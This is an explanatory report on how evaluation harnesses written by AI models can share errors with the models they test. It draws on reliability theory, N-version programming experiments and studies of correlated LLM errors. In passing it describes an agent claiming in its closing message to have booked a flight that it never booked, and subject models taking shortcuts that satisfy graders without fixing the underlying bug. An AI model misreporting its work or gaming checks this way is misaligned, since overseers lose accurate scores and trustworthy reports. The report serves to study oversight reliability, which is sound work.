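# Shared Errors When AI Systems Write the Code That Evaluates Their Successors

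## What an evaluation harness does and who now writes it

An evaluation harness is the software that gives an AI model its test tasks, collects its answers, grades them and computes a score. Developers of large language models run these tests during training and before release. They use the scores to compare a new model with its predecessors, to advertise it, and to judge whether it could do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks. Customers and regulators usually see the score but not the software, so a mistake in the harness can mislead them without their noticing.

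People used to write nearly all of this software, but that has changed quickly. AI systems "now write most of the code inside the companies that build them", according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An older model can therefore write the tests for a newer one from the same company. The two share much of their training and can also share mistakes, which the tests can then miss.

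### From task file to score

Two invented tasks show how a harness works. One is a coding task modeled on SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the set-up in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The model receives a real open-source codebase and bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Suppose the codebase is a calendar library, and users complain that its function for counting the days between two dates is sometimes off by one.

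The other task is a short-answer question: how many days passed between 1 January 1896 and 1 January 1904? The right answer is 2,921, which is eight years of 365 days plus one leap day in 1896. There was no leap day in 1900 because the Gregorian calendar omits it in century years not divisible by 400.

Each task begins as an entry in a task file. The entry for the question contains its wording and a reference answer. The entry for the coding task contains the bug report, a pointer to one exact version of the library, and the tests that the repaired code must pass. The programmer decides where the reference answer comes from (a textbook, a hand calculation, another model) and which dates the tests cover. Errors at this stage are common enough to limit scores on well-known benchmarks. Anthropic notes that results often level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have no solution.

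The harness then turns the entry into a prompt, the text that the model reads. The programmer chooses the wording, whether to include worked examples, and what format to request, such as a last line that starts with "Answer:". In the coding task, the programmer also chooses whether to show the model the tests or only the bug report.

The harness then runs the model on each task. The question takes a single call to the model. The coding task takes longer because the model works as an agent, opening and editing files, running programs and reacting to the results inside an isolated copy of the library. The programmer sets the time limit, the tools and the maximum output length, and decides whether the agent can reach the internet. A January 2026 guide from Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls each attempt at a task a "trial" and the complete record of a trial a "transcript".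 Anthropic runs several trials per task because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

The harness's parser extracts the answer from the model's output. Programmers often write a search pattern that picks out the number after the word "Answer". A pattern that allows only digits stops at the comma in "2,921" and returns "2". The programmer also has to decide which number to take when the model writes two, and what to record when the pattern finds none. The coding task requires less interpretation because the parser can compare the library's files before and after the run, but someone must still choose whether to collect every changed file or only those in certain folders.

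The grader decides whether an answer passes. For a question, it may compare two strings of characters, compare two numbers within some tolerance, or be another language model that reads and judges the answer. For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that call a function with known inputs and check the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which an agent builds a small server and unit tests check that it works. The programmer chooses how many tests must pass and whether to check that a repair left the rest of the library intact.

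Last, the harness combines the verdicts into a score, which also involves choices. Suppose a model fixes the calendar bug in one trial out of four. The task adds 0.25 to the total if the harness averages over trials, but 1 if it gives credit for any success. The programmer must also decide whether to count a crashed run as a failure, repeat it or exclude it.

These choices are routine, but a bad one can be mistaken for a finding about the model. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post by the vendor Arize, describes a case from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra. A newer model appeared to have improved on a test that involved database queries. It had started adding a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a query returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The post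 is a second-hand account of one case, but it clearly shows how a real difference between models can raise a score without being a difference in the skill under test.

### Author, subject and shared mistakes

The author model is the model that wrote or repaired a piece of evaluation material. The subject model is the model being tested. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the parser for the calendar question and Claude Opus 4.7 answered it, Opus 4.5 would be the author model and Opus 4.7 the subject model. Both belong to the same model family, a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or earlier weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model behaves). Opus 4.7 is also a successor of Opus 4.5, because it is a later model in the same family.

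A grader can accept a wrong answer, which is called a false pass, or reject a right one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes that it has booked a flight when the test environment's database holds no reservation. A grader would wrongly pass this run if it read only the agent's closing message instead of checking the database.

A false fail occurs when a grader rejects a right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 received one on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, after it found a loophole in the policy while working on a flight booking. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user than the expected one, but the evaluation as written counted it as a failure. An airline might agree with the failing grade, since the loophole was in its own policy. Whoever writes a grader has to decide what counts as right, and sometimes does so without noticing.

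A common-mode error is an error that occurs in two supposedly separate components because of a shared cause. The idea comes from reliability engineering. A plant may install two pumps so that it can keep running if one fails, but if both draw power from the same line, losing that line stops both pumps.

The calendar question shows the same thing in a harness. Suppose the author model treats 1900 as a leap year, computes the reference answer as 2922, and writes it into the task file. A subject model with the same wrong rule also answers 2922, and the grader accepts it, which is a false pass. A subject model that applies the correct rule for century years answers 2921, and the grader rejects it, which is a false fail.

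In the coding task, the same wrong rule causes an error that is harder to notice. The author model writes tests for dates in 2023 and 2024 but none for 1900, because the rule doesn't treat 1900 as a special case. The subject model's repaired function adds a leap day every fourth year without exception, and it passes every test. A function that handled 1900 correctly would also pass, so the two would get the same score.

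A common-mode error requires only that two models learned the same wrong rule. Neither model has to plant a fault on purpose, as sabotage would require.

### How much of the code AI models write

Whether such errors matter in practice depends partly on how often AI models write evaluation code. The companies publish figures for code in general. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when it released Claude Code, its programming agent. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution as developers say they've* (2026) gave an earlier company estimate of 70% to 90%.

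Anthropic's 80% figure covers lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude, and its attribution system has gaps. The remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person typed either. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Evaluation code often begins as such scripts, so the higher estimate may be more accurate for harnesses, though Anthropic has not measured this.

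OpenAI's figure is similar but has less evidence behind it. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code, but added that it was hard to know what percentage was not AI-written. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) described the remark as part of a pattern of AI companies' leaders citing numbers that flatter their products, and called the evidence on productivity much more contested than the headline. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the weekly output tokens (the units of text that a model produces) inside OpenAI. That figure shows which AI tool the staff use but doesn't measure how much of the company's code AI writes.

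The nearest available figure for Google DeepMind covers Google as a whole. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Engineers approve that code before Google uses it. By October, Pichai was saying that the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead (Fraga, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, 2026).

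These companies are probably well ahead of ordinary software firms. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The comparison is loose because the survey covers an earlier period and includes code that AI helped with as well as code it wrote.

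The share of lines written by AI may also overstate its share of the work. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, raised the possibility that AI code is more than twice as wordy as human code for the same function. If it were exactly twice as wordy, 80% of the lines would still deliver about two thirds of the function (40 parts against 20). Chan and colleagues report a measure based on work instead of lines. The proportion of research and development at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

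These figures cover code or research work of every kind and don't isolate evaluation code, so the share of harness code that AI models write remains unknown. There are only a few statements that models take part in evaluation work. OpenAI has said that it uses code-executing agents in "training, evaluating, and securing future models", according to a May 2026 METR report cited by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says that the team used early versions of that model to "diagnose test results and evaluations" during its development, so the model took part in its own evaluation. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about Claude Opus 4.6.

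Some headlines took OpenAI's statement to mean that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called this an overstatement, since other software firms already used AI for deployments, debugging and test results. The correction is fair, but it also means that using models this way is routine. A model that diagnoses a failed evaluation may propose a change to the harness, and a person in a hurry may accept it.

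Anthropic uses models as graders in its research. A Claude model judged whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded when the company measured their success rate. Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, had Claude models suggest a next step, and used a separate Claude to judge whether the model's or the human's step was better. The judge rated the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model compared, as better 64% of the time. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the human's step was already strong, and the judge rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't always favor Claude, but it could still have a milder bias.

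People still write some of the evaluation tools. In an April 2026 project on an open problem in AI safety, Claude agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

A company's evaluation code doesn't always come from its own models. Google's engineers use Gemini, Google's own model family, but some staff at Google DeepMind may also use Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. If one of them used it to write a test for Gemini, the model that wrote the test and the model being tested would belong to different families. So even if we know that AI wrote a harness, we may not know how much that AI has in common with the model being tested.

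Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that organisations need tools to "validate and verify" that AI systems' work is correct. Evaluation harnesses are such tools, and AI systems now help build them. It remains an open question whether code written by one model family can be used to evaluate that same family fairly.

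## How a shared error changes a score

Three quantities determine the score that a harness reports. One is p, the share of tasks that the model truly solves. Another is the false-pass rate a, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The last is the false-fail rate b, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer adds to the score unless the grader rejects it, and a wrong answer adds to the score if the grader accepts it, so

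reported score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks, and the grader has a false-fail rate of 2% and a false-pass rate of 5%. Out of every 100 tasks, the grader credits 58.8 of the 60 right answers and 2 of the 40 wrong ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the reported score of 60.8% isn't misleading.

### A shortcut that one family takes more often

A shortcut is a way to satisfy a grader without doing the task as intended. In the calendar task, an agent could make its function return the right number for the dates in the bug report and leave the general rule broken. Suppose the subject model fails to solve 40 of every 100 tasks and takes a shortcut like this on 10 of those 40. An author model from the same family wrote the grader, which accepts these shortcuts 60% of the time because the author model also treats such code as a reasonable fix. The grader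 accepts the other 30 wrong answers at the ordinary rate of 5%. The score becomes 58.8 + 6 + 1.5 = 66.3%.

Now take a model from another family that also solves 60% of the tasks but uses the shortcut on only 2 of every 100. Its score is 58.8 + 1.2 + 1.9 = 61.9%, so two equally able models end up 4.4 points apart. The gap arises because the grader is lenient about a mistake that the first model makes more often. The grader isn't recognizing or favoring its own family here, since it accepts the shortcut equally often from both models.

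Even a better rival, one that truly solved 64% of the tasks, would score 65.6% with the same 2% of shortcuts and rank second. Adding more tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, because it would reduce the random error but leave the 4.4-point gap unchanged. The standard error of a score of 66.3% is about 1.5 points with 1,000 tasks and about 0.5 points with 10,000.

A wrong reference answer, like the one in the calendar question, raises the score of a successor that makes the same mistake and lowers the score of a model from another family that answers correctly. Suppose the author model gets two of 100 reference answers wrong in this way. If the successor and the rival each actually answer 60 questions correctly and the grader makes no other errors, the successor scores 62 and the rival 58.

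### When the ranking survives

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see which errors matter for a comparison. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a statistics paper from January 2026, writes it as a straight line, which in the present symbols is

reported score = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for every model, the same line relates each model's true success rate to its score. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the line slopes upward, so the model with the higher true success rate gets the higher score. The errors still distort the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, in which the raw score is too high for models with a true success rate below 75% and too low for models above it. The slope is 0.6, so a true lead of ten points shrinks to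 six.

Error rates of that size do occur when a language model grades answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. That grader's slope is about 0.5, so about half of any true lead is missing from the measured scores. Another grader in the review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The 5% and 2% in the worked example are therefore somewhat optimistic for this type of grader.

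The ranking can be wrong when a or b differs between the models, because their scores then follow different lines. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reversed when two larger models graded their answers to the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead, but Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind and Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. With Mistral Large, the slope was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

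The cause can't have been favoritism within a family, because the Gemma grader marked down the Gemma model, and the Mistral grader did much the same. Fiedler's case is evidence that unequal error rates can reverse a ranking and that sharing a family with the grader doesn't always help the subject.

Someone who knows a and b can solve the formula for p and correct the score:

p = (reported score − a) / (1 − a − b)

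The correction works only with the error rates for the model being evaluated. In the shortcut example, an evaluator who used the usual 5% and 2%, measured on other models, would correct the score from 66.3% to 65.9%, removing almost none of the error. This model's actual false-pass rate is 18.75%, because 7.5 of its 40 wrong answers pass. With that rate, the formula returns exactly 60%.

Fiedler also tested this by correcting both models' biology scores with one shared set of error rates. Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33.0 points with one grader and 21.8 with the other. A different correction method, which used human-labeled answers from each model separately, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. That method also needs new human labels for every new model, which automatic grading was supposed to avoid.

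### Two checkers that miss the same errors

An evaluator who distrusts one checker may add another. Suppose each misses a share m of the errors it should catch. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability m × m, which is 1% when m = 10%.

If the misses are related, the calculation needs one more term. For any given error, let A equal 1 if the first checker misses it and 0 if it doesn't, and define B the same way for the second checker. The chance that both miss is the average of A × B, which equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give this sum for any two programs whose failures are known. The covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, and each standard deviation here is the square root of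 m(1 − m). Therefore

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

With m = 10% and r = 0.5, the two checkers together miss 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% of errors. The second checker catches only 45% of what the first one missed, whereas an unrelated checker would have caught 90%. To get the combined miss rate back to 1% at the same correlation, each checker would have to miss slightly under 2% of errors instead of 10%. At r = 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

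Engineers have faced the same problem with hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a system that works as long as two of its three components do. If the system may fail at most once in 1,000 uses, each component can fail up to 1.8% of the time if failures are unrelated, but only about 0.5% of the time with a realistic allowance for common causes.

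The formula for two checkers is exact, but r is an average over one set of errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure probably varies with the input. Two checkers might have a low correlation on ordinary mistakes yet both miss nearly every mistake about century years. An evaluator who measured r only on ordinary mistakes would then overestimate how well the pair catches century-year mistakes.

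### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt, at NASA, and Lee studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority result. The method was modeled on spare hardware parts, and engineers often assumed that separately written programs would also fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee proved that this is almost never true, even if the teams have no contact.

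Their argument starts with a quantity θ(x), the share of all the programs that people might write for a job that would fail on input x. It measures how difficult that input is. Pick one program at random and run it on a random input, and the chance that it fails is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Now pick two programs separately and run both on the same input x. Because the choices are independent, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of that square, and by the definition of variance

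E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that ever comes up is equally difficult.

Date calculations show how large the difference can be. Suppose 2% of inputs span February 1900, half of all programs get those wrong, and no program fails on anything else. The average failure rate is then 1%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.5%, which is 50 times as often. This is because when one program fails, the input must span February 1900, so the other program has an even chance of failing too. In a worked example by Littlewood and colleagues, with five inputs of varying difficulty, the joint failure rate is 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.00336% expected under independence.

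Variation in difficulty also limits what a majority vote can achieve. In a made-up population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that five programs voting together would fail about 100 times less often than one. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail more than 100,000 times less often. On inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

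Joint failures alone are weak evidence of a family-specific error, because two models from rival companies will also fail together on hard tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If each program fails 10 tests out of 100, chance alone would produce one shared failure on average (10 × 10 / 100). But if 80 of the tests are too easy for either program to fail, all the failures are among the other 20, and chance alone would produce five (10 × 10 / 20). The paper reduces this problem by analyzing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, though difficulty can still vary within each group.

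### What a different method changes

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that teams write by different methods, for instance in different languages or with different testing routines. Each method has its own difficulty function, because what is hard under one may be easy under the other. If the methods are A and B, the chance that a program from each fails on the same random input is

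E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose programs written by method A fail half the time on the 1900 dates, as before. Programs written by method B handle those dates correctly but fail half the time on a different 2% of inputs, those that give the later date first. Each method still has an average failure rate of 1%, but an A program and a B program never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

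Such luck is hard to count on, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied the model to data from the Knight–Leveson experiment, in which programmers at two universities separately wrote versions of the same program.

A mixed pair always fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because the square of θ_A − θ_B can't be negative. It can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. If B programs fail on 80% of the 1900 dates where A programs fail on 50%, the mixed pair fails together on 0.8% of all inputs, while two A programs fail together on only 0.5%. Replacing a capable author model with a weak one from another company could therefore let more errors through.

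The two models were built for human programmers, so applying them to AI is an inference. A model family seems to correspond to a method, since its training shapes which inputs are difficult for it. An author model and its successor would then have similar difficulty functions, and models from different companies would have less similar ones. How much less similar would have to be measured, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

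A joint failure produces a false pass only when the subject's wrong answer matches the wrong reference answer. If the two answers differ, the grader rejects the subject's, as it should.

### A table of authors and subjects

An experiment could measure the effect directly. Several author models would each write a grader for the same tasks, and several subject models would attempt the tasks. People would then identify the subjects' wrong answers, and the experimenters would run every grader on them. The results would fit in a table with a row for each author, a column for each subject, and a false-pass rate in each cell.

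The table below has invented figures for two families, A and B, in two situations.

| Author of the grader | Subject A (no shared error) | Subject B (no shared error) | Subject A (shared error) | Subject B (shared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from family A | 12% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| Model from family B | 8% | 5% | 8% | 10% |

In both situations, the grader from family A accepts 12% of subject A's wrong answers, the highest rate in the table. In the situation without a shared error, this rate is high partly because family A writes lenient graders, which accept 4 percentage points more of either subject's wrong answers. Subject A's mistakes are also harder to spot, so either grader accepts 3 points more of them. Together, these two effects account for the whole difference between this 12% and the 5% of subject B's wrong answers that family B's grader accepts.

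With a shared error, a score is no longer the sum of an author effect and a subject effect, because each grader is most lenient toward its own family. The own-family cells average 11% and the others 7%, whereas both average 8.5% without a shared error. Statisticians call the part of the scores that the sum doesn't explain an interaction. If the table is complete, comparing the two averages isolates the interaction, because every author and every subject has equal weight in each average.

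The fairness of a comparison depends on the interaction between author and subject. A lenient author raises every subject's false-pass rate by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking, as the straight-line formula shows. A subject whose mistakes are hard to spot gets an undeserved advantage from every author, so changing authors wouldn't remove it. If both subjects truly solve 60% of the tasks, subject A leads by 1.2 points without a shared error, whichever family wrote the grader. With the shared error, it leads by 2.4 points under its own family's grader but trails by 0.8 points under the other family's, so the winner depends on which family wrote the grader.

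*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) comes closest to measuring such a table. It studied models repairing code after a change to a software library, with tests written by the repairing model or by other models determining which repairs were released. On the 21 tasks for which every model had written usable tests, the models' tests released 16.1% of their own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models', which shows no sign of an own-model effect. With only 30 to 70 wrong repairs per model, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The skill of the test writer seemed to matter more. On one group of tasks, tests written by Qwen3-8B, a small model, released 13.2% of its 76 wrong repairs, while those from a separate test writer released 2.6%, but a small model may write weak tests for every model's repairs, not just its own.

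*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a much larger table. Six small models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing which model had given them. After adjustment for lenient judges and for answers that were easy to accept, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than the others', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A judge that would otherwise accept a wrong answer 20% of the time would accept it about 37% to 68% of the time if the answer were its own.

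Part of this may be a general preference for their own answers, since the models also tended to favor their own correct ones. The preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers on average, but it varied widely between models. Jin and colleagues also had the models judge answers directly, whereas a grader written as code applies fixed rules and may reflect less of its author's preference.

Successors are a different case because they resemble the author model but are not identical to it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how models judged their own solutions, those of related models, and those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong solutions more often when the solutions were their own or a relative's, but slightly less often when they came from other families. This is consistent with a family-specific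 error, but it could also arise because stronger models tend to have stronger relatives, whose remaining mistakes are harder for any model to spot. Separating the two explanations would require adjusting for authors and subjects, as Jin and colleagues did.

Filling in the table for real harnesses would be laborious but feasible. To measure a false-pass rate of 10% to within 2 points, an experimenter needs about 860 wrong answers from each subject, all checked independently of the graders under study. Each author model should also write several graders, because a bug in a single grader might be a chance mistake that isn't typical of the model's family.

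## How often programs and answers from AI models fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect separately written programs to fail on the same inputs, but only experiments can show how often they do. Researchers have run such experiments on human programmers, coding agents, and models that answer questions or judge answers.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written by students at two American universities (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). All the students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program read simulated radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each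 program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests differed for each program because a single set might have filtered out the shared faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post by a software researcher.

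About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which they had already corrected based on an earlier experiment. Every shared fault in their preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so teaching at one of them wasn't the cause.

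The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. They concluded that voting may still help, but less than the assumption of independence predicts.

They also questioned a common argument about testing. Some engineers proposed running two programs on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the two agreed, so that nobody had to find the right answers by hand. This method is safe only if the programs rarely make identical mistakes. A developer who accepts a reference answer because two AI models agree on it makes the same assumption about the models.

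### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, and asked each model for separate versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. This made 69 configurations with one attempt each, and 48 of them produced a program that passed 200 random tests.

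On one million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is much lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, largely because one bad program failed on 10,469 inputs. Its chance overlaps with the other programs account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that program, the expected number would be about 30, and at least 419 joint failures would remain, about 14 times as many as expected.

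Ron and colleagues also found 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Only 21 programs failed at all, so 16 of them must have shared one set of failures, which gives 120 pairs, and two others must have shared a different set. A third of the 48 programs therefore failed on the same 419 inputs.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. Random tests rarely catch this mistake. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing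 200 random tests.

If Ron and colleagues had used one of these 16 programs as their reference, the other 15 would probably have received perfect scores, because the outputs are all yes-or-no values and programs with the same fault tend to get the same ones wrong. Each of the 27 correct programs would have received 419 false fails. The wrong leap-year rule had the same effect in the calendar question, but the programs here are real.

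A smaller group of faults came from an ambiguity in the specification about whether a program should compare the angle between two lines or the angle on the other side. The choice matters in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't use the same angle as the reference program. The mistake closely resembles the one about cosines in 1986.

Ron and colleagues attribute the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity behind the shared faults they studied. The circle mistake fits Knight and Leveson's view better, since the requirement is clear and only the geometry is difficult. A more careful specification would probably have prevented the angle mistake but not the circle mistake, which was much more common.

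Using a different company's agent only modestly reduced how often programs failed in the same way. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the failures were identical in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) and in 87 of 158 pairs from different ones (55%). Codex, which ran OpenAI's models, was the exception, as none of its 11 accepted programs failed on any input. OpenAI's models may not make the circle mistake, but one specification isn't enough to show that they share fewer faults with other models.

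To measure the benefit of voting, Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took the majority result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, but it would have fallen to about 0.3 if the failures had been independent. Voting almost eliminates faults that occur in only one program, including most of those in the worst program. It can't correct the circle mistake when two members of the group have it, as in 4,400 of the groups, about a quarter. The share with no failures was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups.

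These figures don't show that coding agents are more reliable than people. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment, and suggests that the use of students explains the difference.

### Contest problems and the gain from voting

One specification isn't enough to tell whether such overlap is typical. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 contest-style programming problems, using five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. GPT-5-mini helped generate the test inputs, so the researchers left it out of the twelve to avoid bias. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions.

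To measure overlap, they divided the shared failures in excess of chance by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce:

Z = (shared failures − expected shared failures) / standard deviation

In the earlier example of two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests, the standard deviation is about 0.9, so three shared failures would give a Z of about 2.2. A Z of zero means no more overlap than independence predicts, and a negative Z means the programs tend to fail on different tests.

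The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more alike on edge cases. However, Z also depends on the number of tests. It reaches its maximum, the square root of one less than that number, when two programs fail exactly the same tests. The maximum is 3 for a problem's ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for its edge cases, which numbered 20.6 on average. The average Z values are about 68% and 77% of these maximums, so the overlap is large for both kinds of input and the difference between them is fairly small.

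These averages come only from the 19% of programs that were partly right. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% that failed a basic check, and another 40% passed every test. They also removed problems that were too easy or too hard for most models. The values of Z therefore measure how similar the failures are when programs fail, but not how often two programs fail together in ordinary use.

Overlap was higher when the same model wrote both programs than when different models did, by 0.36 on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost none. Asking one model for a second version of a grader "in a different style" would therefore add little independence.

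Voting helped only slightly. An average program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for three programs voting together and 91% for five. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with what voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain. When all the programs came from one model, groups of three achieved only 27% and groups of five 24%. The best pair of models reached 97%, while the best single model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, reached 98%.

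Counting shared test failures can also miss shared mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found one problem on which 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most contained the same mistake. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on its layout. The mistake produced different failures depending on the rest of the program.

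### When two models give the same wrong answer

Checking an answer against a reference answer misses a shared mistake only when the two wrong answers match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions, using results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if the choices were random.

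Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they were more accurate or came from the same company, but the relative size of these effects depended on the leaderboard. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 14 percentage points more often than an average pair, while sharing a company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, sharing a company added 7, and sharing a basic architecture added another 8.

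Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, because wrong answers that matched the key were counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, since some of their right answers were marked wrong. In several cases the overstatement was especially large for models from the same company. This experiment is the closest of these to an author model writing reference answers for its own family, though the models wrote no code.

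Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. They calculated how often two models agree and compared this with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

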